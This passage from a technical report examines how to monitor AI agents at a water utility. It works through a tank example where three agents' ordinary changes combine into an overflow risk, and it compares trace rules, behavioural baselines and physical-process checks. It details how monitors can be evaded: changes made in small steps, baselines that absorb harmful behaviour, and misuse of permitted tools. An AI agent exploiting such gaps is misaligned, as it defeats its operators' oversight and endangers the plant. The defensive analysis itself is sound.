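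The cumulative sum can still be too slow. The alarm agent in the example raises the high-level limit by one percentage point a week. Suppose the weekly change normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each step then has z = 1.25 and adds 0.75 to the sum, which passes 4 in the sixth week. The limit is then 96%, well past the 93% at which the combination becomes dangerous. Comparing the limit with its approved value would have caught the problem sooner. The cumulative sum is more useful for behaviour that has no approved value, such as how often an agent reverses a decision.

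There is little evidence on how well any detector handles slow changes by AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests threats that build up across sessions.

### Rare behaviour and dangerous behaviour

All these methods measure how unusual behaviour is, which is a poor guide to danger at the tank. Suppose each of the three agents makes a common change, one with a probability of 0.4 given the agent's previous step. The maintenance agent often withdraws a pump after reading the inspection dates, the alarm agent often adjusts a limit after counting nuisance alarms, and the energy agent often moves a setpoint after reading prices. Together, these changes remove the tank's safety margin, but they score only 2.7. In the same week, a manager asks the energy agent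 for a cost report, which it has never written before. The agent opens the accounts folder (probability 0.02) and emails a file (0.05). This task is harmless but scores 6.9.

A baseline for the asset does better, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that over the past year the standby pump was out of service 10% of the time, the alarm limit was above 93% for 20% of the time, and the setpoint was above 83% for 30%. Operators also lowered the setpoint below 75% for 0.5% of the time, for pipe repairs. If these conditions were independent, the scores for two states of the tank would be:

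| State of T-200 | Share of time | Score (−ln) | Enough time to prevent an overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby out, limit above 93%, setpoint above 83% | 0.6% | 5.1 | Not always |
| Standby out, limit at or below 93%, setpoint below 75% | 0.04% | 7.8 | Yes |

The safer state gets the higher score because operators rarely lower the setpoint. The dangerous state would also have occurred for about 53 hours during the year. Nothing went wrong in that time because the outlet pump happened to keep running, and the baseline would include those hours as normal.

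The same problem occurs in office systems. LEGION's compliance analysts sometimes open many files in a short time as part of their work, which can resemble data theft. *ProvAgent* (2026) uses a language model to review alerts and instructs it to call behaviour an anomaly only if it is suspicious in itself as well as different from similar harmless behaviour. At a plant, the equivalent is to check whether an unusual change reduces the time operators have or increases the time they need. The cost report does neither, so the monitor could log it without disturbing anyone.

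Behaviour that stays close to normal is hard to detect by any of these methods, as Sharif acknowledges for AEBA.

### From insiders to AI agents

Much of this work began with employees, and Rimal tested in 13 experiments whether detectors trained on people also work on agents. He converted employees' activity logs and agents' execution traces into the same set of behavioural features, then applied an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a clustering model. An isolation forest trained on 329,000 user-days of insider-threat data kept 97% of its detection power on agent traces. On benchmarks of agents calling tools, it did slightly better than models trained on those benchmarks.

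The study also found an apparent blind spot for "tool misuse", in which an agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way. On synthetic profiles of this behaviour, the AUROC was about 0.52, barely better than guessing. This would be serious for the tank, where all three changes came through permitted tools. But Rimal attributes the result to circular reasoning in how he made the synthetic data. On 500 trajectories from the ATBench collection, the same category scored between 0.81 and 0.94.

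The ATBench result is more reassuring about tool misuse in general than about the tank. Zavrak, who used the same collection, describes its trajectories as manually curated, with a median of two or three tool calls. Such short runs can't contain a combination spread over a week. Rimal's "cross-domain" transfer is from employees' records to agents' records, not from IT to a physical plant. None of the experiments tests whether a baseline can link a maintenance record to a water level.

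The 97% is also a relative figure, so a weak detector could keep nearly all of its power and remain weak. The older research on employees is also limited, because much of it relies on a single synthetic source, the CERT insider-threat dataset. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies based on that dataset to identify biases in their methods and reported performance. A company that starts from an insider-threat model should treat it as a temporary substitute for its own history.

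### New agents and changed models

A new agent has no history, so Sharif proposes comparing it with a peer group, a set of agents with a common purpose, and requiring a signed statement of membership so that an agent can't join a group with looser standards. The company can then shift gradually from the group's baseline to the agent's own. One common formula gives the agent's own average a weight of n/(n + m), where n is the number of shifts on record and m is a number that the company chooses. The group's average gets the remaining weight. With m = 30, an agent that has worked ten shifts gets a weight of 0.25. If it averages eight setpoint changes per shift and its peers average four, the baseline is five.

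But peers have to be comparable. The maintenance and alarm agents at T-200 aren't peers of the energy agent, even though they work on the same tank. An energy agent at a tank with no standby pump might not be a suitable peer either.

An agent with a long history can in effect become a new agent overnight if its developers change its prompt, its tools or the underlying model. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the company using the agent may not be told of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a test in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and says that the version had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same research as a comparison of two versions, so it is not a clear example of a model changing without a new version. The second paper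 also reports that researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests examined models' answers rather than actions at a plant, but an agent's actions also depend on its model.

The company can measure such a change by giving the old and new versions the same set of recorded requests. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that the two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

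D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

If 6 of 200 recorded requests have a different outcome, D is 3%. This could be chance, because in the 2023 research the same version of a model gave different results in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated tests. The company should run the old version twice to see how much its outcomes vary. D also compares only types of outcome. An agent that used to request 83% and now requests 88% has "written a setpoint" both times, so the test should compare the values too.

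*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for a new model version. The operator immediately suspends the agent, discards its baseline and recent records, builds a new baseline through a validation run, and reinstates the agent only if the agent passes. The reasoning is sound because comparing a new model with an old baseline can produce false alarms or false confidence. Suspending the energy agent would cause little disruption, since the PLC keeps holding its last setpoint. But if that setpoint is 88%, an operator should first restore the approved value.

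The procedure works only if the company knows that the model has changed. AEBA has a signed event for deployments, and the monitor treats an abrupt change in behaviour without one as suspicious. If a model may change without notice, running the recorded requests every day would give similar protection.

### Seasons, bad habits and when to relearn

Normal behaviour at a plant changes with the seasons. Electricity prices peak at different hours in summer and winter, so the energy agent moves the setpoint at different times. A 90-day baseline learned in winter would make ordinary behaviour in July look strange. With several years of data, the company can compare July with earlier Julys. Otherwise it can use features that depend less on the season, such as how long after a price change the agent acts. An overhaul that happens once a year gives the baseline few examples, so it's easier to enter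 it in the monitor's calendar than to wait for the baseline to learn it.

A baseline can also learn bad behaviour as normal if the behaviour was present during learning or changed slowly enough for the baseline to follow it. Sharif's 90-day baseline is meant to counter slow changes, since a widening gap between it and the 24-hour baseline is a warning sign. At the tank, this protection would end about 13 weeks after the alarm limit reached 98%, when the 90-day record would contain no other value and the two baselines would agree again. The stored approved value of 90% doesn't change, so it remains the better reference.

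Automatic updating makes the problem worse. The university monitor adds sessions to its baseline only when their overall risk score is low, which keeps out obvious attacks but lets in attacks made in small steps. TraceAegis never discards an order of actions that it has accepted, so after one bad run in the learning data, it accepts the same order from then on. Before learning from a period, the company should check the records against its trace rules and remove any time when the tank broke its safety constraint. In the example above, this would have removed the 53 hours.

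A list of events that require relearning the baseline is more useful than a fixed date for doing it. These events include a change to an agent's model, prompt or tools, a change to the plant, and a steady rise in harmless alarms. The company should keep the old baseline running until the new one has covered enough events, and have a person approve the switch. An alarm alone shouldn't trigger relearning, because relearning the baseline with that behaviour included would then be the quickest way to silence a correct alarm.

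### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used machine learning to find intruders on their networks, despite extensive research on it. They argued that finding attacks is a fundamentally harder task than those at which machine learning succeeds. *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists their six reasons:

- Machine learning is better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding things that differ from them.
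- Mistakes are very expensive.
- A detector's result is hard to translate into something an operator can act on.
- Normal behaviour varies enormously.
- Sound evaluation is difficult.
- Attackers adapt.

Most of these apply to the tank. An operator can't tell from a score of 6.9 whether to call a technician or ignore it, and the cost report shows how easily normal work can look abnormal.

One reply is that an agent at a plant is a much narrower subject than a whole network. Forrest and colleagues similarly chose privileged programs over human users because the programs have a limited and fairly stable range of behaviour. An energy agent with three tools might be similarly predictable, and Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended keeping the scope narrow. This reply is much weaker for an agent with a web browser or a command line, or for one whose model changes every few months.

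Another reply is to train the detector on examples of attacks, so that it looks for similarity to those attacks instead of deviation from normal behaviour. Zavrak's detectors do this, and their main dataset contains 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 harmless ones. No plant has thousands of recorded hazardous combinations, and a detector trained on known ones loses the main advantage of a baseline.

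Language models can partly solve the problem of interpretation. ProvAgent's reviewer has to cite the operations that support its verdict, which is more useful to an operator than a number. For T-200, the reviewer would also need the current state of the plant, because "the energy agent raised the setpoint" sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the standby pump is out of service.

The point about evaluation has held up best. When Zavrak divided the data at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 because it had learned to recognise the tasks. An earlier detector for agent traces, which Zavrak cites, had a false-positive rate of 66.7%. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) argues that reported scores become meaningless once researchers test on realistic data, in which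 attacks are rare. That is probably too sweeping, since a careful test on separate tasks is still informative, but it gives a company good reason to distrust any vendor's figure until it has tried the detector on its own records.

At T-200, the state condition with limits of 93% and 83% therefore detects the known combination better than any learned score. A baseline for the asset is more useful for finding unusual states that engineers can examine in the next hazard analysis and add to the rules if they prove dangerous.

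## Checking actions against the state of the physical process

A monitor can check agents' actions by calculating their physical effects, whether or not the agents' behaviour looks unusual. If the outlet pump at tank T-200 fails, the water rises at the same speed regardless of who changed the settings or how ordinary each change was. The monitor can assess a command by calculating how it would affect the plant in its present condition, and can also check whether the plant responds to commands as expected. Both checks need a model of the equipment, which is a few lines of arithmetic for a tank but a large set of equations for a power grid.

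### Distance to a critical state

*A Multidimensional Critical State Analysis for Detecting Intrusions in SCADA Systems* (Carcano, Coletta and colleagues, 2011) proposed a monitor that works from a list of critical states, which are combinations of values that engineers consider dangerous. *Advanced security aspects on Industrial Control Network* (Carcano, 2013) explains the method using the example of a steam pipe with an inlet valve and an outlet valve, each driven by its own PLC. Opening the inlet and closing the outlet are each normal commands, but if the inlet is more than 70% open while the outlet is less than 20% open, pressure builds up and the pipe could explode.

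The monitor keeps a software copy of every PLC register and updates it from network traffic. When a value gets too old, the monitor queries the PLC directly, though owners of fragile older controllers may want to switch these queries off. When the copy matches a listed state, the monitor raises an alert and stores any commands that led there, so that an investigator can distinguish a harmful command from an equipment fault. Each listed state covers every sequence of commands that leads to it, including sequences nobody has thought of. A filter by Nai Fovino, Carcano and Masera uses a similar copy to detect commands that are harmless on their own but disruptive in particular operating states.

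So far this works like the state condition for T-200. The addition is a distance, which shows how close the plant is to a critical state before it gets there. Carcano uses two versions:

- d₁ adds up how far each value is from its critical range.
- dᵥ counts how many values are still outside their critical range.

At T-200, the critical state is a standby pump out of service, an alarm limit of at least 94% and a setpoint of at least 84%, in whole percentage points. If the pump's status counts as 0 or 1, the week looks like this:

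| | Standby pump | Alarm limit | Setpoint | d₁ | dᵥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | In service | 90% | 75% | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 | 3 |
| After Monday | Out | 90% | 75% | 0 + 4 + 9 = 13 | 2 |
| After Wednesday | Out | 98% | 75% | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 |
| After Friday | Out | 98% | 88% | 0 | 0 |

The count is more useful here. On Wednesday it falls to 1, so the monitor can warn operators two days early that one more change would complete the combination. By contrast, d₁ hardly changes on Monday, because it gives the loss of a pump the same weight as one percentage point on the alarm limit. Engineers could rescale the values to correct this, but they would have to choose the scale.

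A system can come close to a critical state during normal operation, so Carcano derives a distance threshold from past operation. Suppose a state is critical when a drain valve is closed and the temperature is above 100 degrees. If the temperature never exceeded 81 degrees with the valve closed during the learning period, the threshold is 19, and any smaller distance is suspicious. Like a baseline, this threshold depends on a clean history. If T-200 had already been in the dangerous state during the learning period, the threshold would be zero and would give no warning.

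Carcano ran a prototype with real ABB controllers and a laboratory rig of pipes, valves and pumps, a setup closer to a working plant than the tests of VIGIL or Tether. In the thesis, Carcano goes too far by claiming that the approach "eliminates the risks of false positives" because an industrial system has a known and finite set of states. An engineer still has to list the critical states, and will get false alarms from any harmless state on that list.

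### Simulating a command before it does damage

Writing such a list for a power grid would be impractical because operators can open and close its lines in too many combinations. Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks*, calculate the consequences of each command instead. They were concerned with commands that have a valid format and can fall within normal operation, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance. Their system works in four steps:

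1. A network monitor finds a command in the SCADA traffic and reads which circuit breakers it would open.
2. It collects the latest measurements from the same network.
3. Power-flow software removes the affected lines from its model of the grid and calculates where the electricity would flow instead.
4. If any remaining line would carry more than its limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

The third step balances the power at every substation i. What the substation generates, minus what it consumes, must equal what it sends to its neighbours k:

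Pᵢ(generated) − Pᵢ(consumed) = Σₖ VᵢVₖ [Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)]

V is the voltage, θ is its phase angle, and G and B describe how well the line between two substations conducts. A second set of equations does the same for reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing work. Opening a line changes G and B, so the software must find new voltages and angles that restore the balance. It approximates them in repeated rounds, and Lin and colleagues vary the number of rounds depending on the command so that the answer arrives in time.

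Opening only three lines could overload a simulated grid. On a model with 2,736 substations, the check took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78% false positives and 0.01% false negatives. The proposed way to limit the damage is to use existing relays, which can reconnect a line after it opens.

The calculation covers only the steady state the grid settles into after a command. *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses* (Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer) reports cases in which that final state looked safe but the generators swung outside their permitted frequency range before reaching it. A tank can have the same problem. Suppose the standby pump is out and the water level settles at 83%. If the working pump then fails, operators have 21 minutes before the level reaches the 98% alarm limit. If it fails when the level has overshot to 86%, they have only 12.

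### Calculating the warning time at T-200

Simulating Friday's command by itself would reveal nothing wrong at T-200, because the PLC would let the water rise to 88% and hold it there. The danger appears only when the simulation also stops the outlet pump, so the monitor should calculate how long operators would have to respond if the pump failed after the change.

Operators notice a rise either from the alarm or from their half-hourly look at the level. If V is the tank's volume in m³, q the inflow in m³ an hour, A the alarm limit and L the level (both in percent), the minutes left before overflow are:

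- after the alarm: 60 × V × (100 − A) / (100 × q)
- after the half-hourly check, in the worst case: 60 × V × (100 − L) / (100 × q) − 30

The longer of these two times is the warning time. It must be at least 2 minutes if the standby pump is available and at least 20 minutes if it isn't, because the technician then has to close the inlet valve by hand. For L, the monitor should use the current level or the requested setpoint, whichever is higher. At 14:00 on Friday the water is still at 75%, so a calculation based on the current level alone would give 45 minutes and allow the change.

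| Request | After the alarm | After the half-hourly check | Warning time | Minimum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: withdraw the standby pump | 30 min | 45 min | 45 min | 20 min | Allow |
| Wednesday: raise the alarm limit to 98% | 6 min | 45 min | 45 min | 20 min | Allow |
| Friday: raise the setpoint to 88% | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min | 20 min | Refuse |

When the energy agent makes the third request, the effects of Monday's and Wednesday's requests are already in the numbers, so the monitor doesn't need to store the fact that they belong to a pattern. If the company doesn't trust operators to look at the level every half hour on a busy shift, it can leave that time out of the calculation. Wednesday's request would then fail at once, with 6 minutes against a minimum of 20.

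The same calculation catches combinations that nobody has listed. Suppose the standby pump is out, the alarm limit is 93% and the setpoint is 83%, which the state condition permits. A fourth agent, which manages the wells, then asks to raise the inflow from 200 to 300 m³ an hour. No rule covers the wells, but the warning time would fall from 21 minutes to 14, so the monitor blocks the request. It would allow an inflow of up to 210 m³ an hour.

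This works because the formula includes the inflow. The monitor would miss a muted alarm unless engineers had also included the mute status. The company has to list everything that affects the warning time instead of listing dangerous combinations, and that list is usually shorter.

### Comparing the sensors with the model

The warning time is only as good as the readings behind it. A monitor can test these by predicting each reading from the previous one and comparing the prediction with what the sensor shows. The difference is the residual:

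predicted level = last measured level + 100 × (inflow − outflow) × time / V

residual = measured level − predicted level

Suppose the outlet pump at T-200 is worn and moves less water than it should. The PLC runs the pump faster to keep the level at the setpoint, so the level stays normal and no alarm sounds. At the new speed, a healthy pump would move 230 m³ an hour. With 200 m³ an hour flowing in, the model predicts that the tank will lose 5 m³ in ten minutes, or 0.5% of its volume. The level doesn't change, so the residual is 0.5 percentage points.

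A single residual of that size could be sensor noise, so the residuals are added up using the same cumulative sum as for baselines. With an allowance of 0.2 and an alarm level of 1, the sum goes from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The alarm sounds at the fourth reading, after 40 minutes, and operators learn that the pump is failing before it stops.

A frozen sensor produces larger residuals. If the pump stops while the sensor keeps reporting 88%, the model predicts a rise of 3.3 percentage points in ten minutes, but the reading does not change. A second sum for negative residuals would pass the alarm level at the first comparison. The tank would then be 26 minutes from overflowing, which gives the technician enough time. But this check requires accurate data on whether the pump is running. If false data also shows the pump running normally, the prediction matches the frozen reading and the residual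 is zero.

Residuals would not reveal Friday's combination, because the water is at its 88% setpoint and the plant is responding to its commands exactly as predicted. The company therefore needs the warning time to detect the danger and the residuals to check whether the warning time is reliable.

### A language model's proposals, tested on SWaT data

Researchers often test such methods on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a water treatment plant built for research and training in the security of industrial control systems. The July 2019 version covers three hours of normal operation and one hour of attacks, in 78 columns and 14,996 rows, or about one row a second. Researchers can train a model on the normal hours and test whether it detects the attacks. Because the data consists of plant readings, it suits checks on the physical process but is less useful for testing whether a monitor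 can connect a tank's readings to a maintenance calendar.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used the attack portion to test whether software could screen a language model's proposals. The test used the level of one SWaT tank, where anything above 1,000 mm counts as a breach. TimesFM, a Google model trained to forecast series of numbers, predicts the next 24 readings from the last 720. If the predicted peak is too high, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The software rejects any proposal outside set limits, estimates how each of the others would change the forecast, and chooses the one with the lowest peak. It takes no action if none of them improves on leaving the tank alone.

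In 15 trials with artificial rises in the level, the system prevented five breaches. When two older types of neural network replaced TimesFM as the forecaster, it prevented four and two. The comparison is less favourable to TimesFM than it seems, because no water moved in any trial and each version was measured against its own forecasts. TimesFM forecast a level above 1,000 mm in only eight trials, and the system prevented five of those eight breaches. The network that prevented four breaches had forecast only four, so it prevented all of them.

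The simulation of the proposals is also very simple. It multiplies the drain rate by the elapsed time and subtracts the result from the forecast. This assumes that every drain works as proposed, so the simulation could not detect a blocked valve or a full tank downstream. The limits allow a drain of up to 60 mm per step. If a step is one reading, that would remove a metre of water in about 17 seconds, which is implausible for an ordinary valve. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line estimate leaves out inflow and sensor lag, among other effects, and suggest a calibrated plant simulator instead.

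The software did not carry out any physically invalid proposal, which is a useful result for this type of screen. The screen would not have helped at T-200, though. A forecast that extends recent readings would show a steady 88% on Friday evening, because it doesn't account for a possible pump failure.

### When the plant changes after the check

A correct decision can become wrong before the command reaches the equipment. The energy agent might request a higher setpoint while the standby pump is in service, then wait 40 minutes for an operator's approval. If the maintenance agent withdraws the pump in the meantime, the approved command relies on a pump that is no longer in service. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "execution gap" for the release of a command that was acceptable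 when it was decided on but no longer is.

In their design, each command carries the conditions it assumes and a time limit, and a service rechecks both just before releasing it. The researchers tested this on an emulated production line by pausing the line within 200 milliseconds after an agent or other program had asked to restart a conveyor. When the service checked its own copy of the line's state, 567 of 1,100 restart commands still took effect on a paused line, because the copy lagged behind the controller. When the controller made the check, in the same program cycle that carried out the command, none of 1,100 did. The researchers timed the pauses to cause trouble, so the first figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in a factory.

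A check of present conditions can also miss an interruption that is already over. When an operator paused the line and restarted it before the command took effect, the controller found the line running and carried out 285 of 1,000 outdated commands. D'Agati and colleagues solved this by giving the line's state a version number that rises with every change and having the controller reject any command with an old number. The number must rise only when the line's own state changes. When it rose with every update anywhere in the system, at 100 updates a second, the service rejected 64% of valid commands.

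For T-200, a lag of milliseconds is harmless, because the water takes three minutes to rise by 1% and operators can restore the old setpoint. Long waits are the larger risk. In a job shop's event log, the machine's situation had changed for 5% to 43% of decisions that waited an hour, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The broker should therefore calculate the warning time when it sends a command, even if it already did so when the request arrived.

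D'Agati and colleagues used only software controllers, and they state that their system does not provide physical safety. The system checks the conditions that a command declares and any that the operator requires. The energy agent receives no information about the alarm limit, so it would not declare a condition based on that limit. The water company would have to attach the minimum warning time to every request itself.

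### What a physical check depends on

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews eleven lines of research on AI systems that control robots, vehicles and machines, and concludes that none supplies a complete check between a model's proposal and its physical execution. The conclusion applies only to the literature reviewed, and its author heads a company, STATE16. A complete check would have to cover the meaning of the request, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, local operating rules, timing, a fallback and a record for later review. Of these, the warning time covers physical feasibility and part of the timing.

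An example in the review shows how an unreliable estimate can make a feasible action dangerous. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If an obstacle blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the check should reject the movement, however high the model's confidence.

Or also describes handling such uncertainty cautiously, by authorising an action only if it is safe in every state that the evidence allows. At T-200, a setpoint of 83% gives a warning time of 21 minutes with the standby pump out and the alarm limit at 98%. If the level sensor can be wrong by one percentage point, the true level may be 84%, which leaves 18 minutes. The highest acceptable setpoint is then 82%. Errors in the volume or the inflow reduce the margin in the same way, so engineers should use the worst plausible values in the formula.

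Deliberately false readings are harder to handle. Lin and colleagues note that attackers can falsify measurements to hide the real state of a grid until the damage is done, as happened with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. An agent with permission to recalibrate the level sensor could accidentally cause the same problem. A separate float switch with no network connection would give the monitor one reading that no agent can change.

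The time available to check an action depends on the equipment. The tank's formula takes negligible time to compute, and Lin and colleagues' grid calculation takes a fifth of a second. Gopali and colleagues' system takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per decision, and the warehouse robot would travel 2.4 metres in two seconds. For fast machines, engineers have to work out the safe limits beforehand and build them into the controller.

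A physical check covers only the harm its model describes. The warning time concerns overflow, so the company needs a second calculation for the risk of running the tank empty. Neither calculation would detect an agent emailing the plant's network drawings to an outsider, because the water level would stay the same.

### How the three approaches compare

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
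|---|---|---|
| Trace rules | Known combinations, required orders of events, and data leaks | Combinations nobody has written down, and dangers that appear when the plant changes but the thresholds don't |
| Baselines | Unusual behaviour, including kinds nobody predicted | Dangerous states made up of ordinary actions, and bad habits already in the history |
| Checks on the physical process | Any combination that reduces a modelled safety margin, whoever caused it | Data theft, effects outside the model, and false readings that agree with each other |

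At T-200, the warning time can replace the fixed thresholds of 93% and 83%, because it adjusts when the inflow changes. The company should keep the rule that the standby pump must pass a test run before the outlet pump goes out of service, because the water level doesn't show whether anyone has tested the standby pump. The company also still needs a baseline for each agent, because an agent that an outsider has taken over may spend days reading documents before it acts on the tank.

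Whether a company introduces the physical check or the rules first can depend on how much work each takes. For a tank, the physical check is the easier place to start because it needs only one formula and a few readings. For a chemical reactor, building and maintaining a sound model could take more work than writing rules for the few combinations that engineers already fear.

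## Working out how many alarms will be false

Whichever check the water company introduces first, it will sometimes raise a false alarm. The share of alarms that are false depends on both the detector and how rare real danger is. If danger is rare enough, even a detector that makes few mistakes will produce mostly false alarms. Failing to allow for this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is how often the danger occurs.

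*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to software that looks for intruders on computer networks. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

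### Calculating precision with Bayes' rule

The same reasoning gives the precision of a monitor, which is the share of its alarms that are real. Let p be the share of tasks that are dangerous, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Dangerous tasks that raise an alarm make up p × r of all tasks, and harmless tasks that raise one make up (1 − p) × f. Bayes' rule divides the real alarms by all alarms:

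precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the company's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and one task in 20,000 is dangerous, so a real case occurs every ten days on average. For illustration, the monitor has the 2.3% false-positive rate that Tether achieved in one of its coding-agent tests, and it catches every dangerous task:

precision = 0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.99995 × 0.023) ≈ 0.002

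Only about 0.2% of the alarms would be real. Staff would receive about 46 false alarms a day, or 460 for each real case.

| False-positive rate per task | False alarms | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 46 a day | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| 0.5% | 10 a day | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 1 a day | 9% | 6.5% |
| 0.005% | 1 every ten days | 50% | 41% |

The company needs a false-positive rate of 0.05% to get down to one false alarm a day, and even then ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does.

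Axelsson found the same pattern for a small office network. He assumed that the network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The revised version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), treats every ten records as one event. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the network has 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

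His figures for intrusions were assumptions, and so is the company's one in 20,000, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. If dangerous tasks were ten times as common, precision at a 2.3% false-alarm rate would still be only about 2%. The 2.3% is also uncertain, because it comes from 5 false alarms in 218 harmless runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.75% to 5.3%, which for this company means between 15 and 105 false alarms a day.

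Because harmful tasks are rare, a task that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless. This also makes the monitor look better than it is, since almost all tasks are harmless whether or not a monitor is running.

The base-rate problem is worst for detectors that score how unusual a task looks, and less severe for checks that calculate a state. If the warning time at tank T-200 is 6 minutes and the minimum is 20, simple arithmetic shows the danger. False alarms from such a check come mostly from wrong inputs, such as a maintenance record that nobody updated when a standby pump went back into service. Axelsson concedes a related point, that intruders who use a stolen account may leave traces in far more than ten records, which gives a detector more than one chance to notice them.

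### What a published rate counts

A false-positive rate is a share of harmless cases, so it means nothing until someone defines a case. Suppose each of the company's tasks contains 20 actions, and the company has 400 assets, counting servers and databases as well as tanks. On a typical day the 46 false alarms concern 40 different assets. The same alarms then produce four very different rates:

| Unit | Harmless cases a day | Cases with a false alarm | False-positive rate |
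|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 40,000 | 46 | 0.12% |
| Task | 2,000 | 46 | 2.3% |
| Asset, per day | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Day | 1 | 1 | 100% |

An advertised false alarm rate of 0.1% could therefore mean 2 false alarms a day if the vendor counts tasks, or 40 if it counts actions. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem. He had to rescale the results of a US military evaluation before comparing them with his own requirement, because the evaluation assumed 66,000 events a day and he assumed 100,000.

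The unit of counting also affects recall. At T-200, three tasks on three days together created one danger. If a monitor raises its only alarm on Friday, its recall for this case is one in three when the company counts tasks and 100% when it counts assets.

Research on industrial detectors often counts false positives by individual sensor reading. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), for example, defines the false-positive rate as the share of normal timestamps that the detector flags. With one reading a second, a 1% rate means 864 flagged seconds in a normal day. Those seconds could form one 14-minute alarm or 864 separate alarms.

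*DAICS* (2020) shows how much precision can depend on whether it is measured by record or by alarm. Its neural-network detector had a precision of 92% by record on data from the SWaT water treatment plant. It detected 33 of 36 attacks but also raised 645 false alarms, or 6.6 an hour. If each detected attack counts as one real alarm, only about 5% of its alarms were real.

Researchers also disagree about which alarms are false. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) lists twenty false positives after removing duplicates, but classes only six as truly false. The others came from attacks on a different part of the plant, or continued for more than 15 minutes after an attack had ended. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports no false alarms from one detector in normal operation of SWaT, but it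 excludes alarms from valves that sometimes stick, because the detector can't distinguish a fault from an attack. The water company could reasonably do the same, since a stuck valve is a real problem whatever caused it. Its figures would then look better than those of a company that counts such alarms as false.

Even with the same unit and definition, the false-alarm rate depends on the agent's tasks. Auto Mode, the language-model monitor that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, blocked 35.3% of harmless runs in one set of coding tasks and 5.7% in the other.

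### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require a higher score before raising one. Suppose the deviation scores of harmless tasks follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of dangerous tasks follow the same curve around an average of 4. A threshold of 2 gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% and misses 2.3% of dangerous tasks. Raising the threshold to 3.29 cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05%, so the company gets one false alarm a day instead of 46, but it misses 24% of dangerous tasks. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average, so the company has to measure this trade-off on its own records.

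Another way to raise the threshold is to report an alarm only if it lasts for a minimum time. In the SWaT test, requiring DAICS's alarms to last 5 seconds cut false alarms from 6.6 to 1.96 an hour without losing any detections. Requiring 20 seconds cut them to 0.95 an hour, but detected attacks fell from 33 to 28. The longest wait that loses no detections depends on how long the real events last.

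Friday's combination at T-200 lasts for days, so a ten-minute wait would do little harm as long as the outlet pump keeps running. If the pump has already failed, the tank overflows in 36 minutes and the technician needs 20 of them, so the wait would use up 10 of the 16 minutes to spare.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

Suppose the company runs two detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and alerts staff only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless task 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.05%, of the time. The company would then get about one false alarm a day, which is the target it set earlier.

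But detectors often make mistakes about the same events. The result depends on how often the second detector also flags a harmless task that the first has flagged:

| Chance that the second detector also flags it | Combined false-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (independent errors) | 0.05% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.46% | 9 |
| 50% | 1.15% | 23 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 2.3% | 46 |

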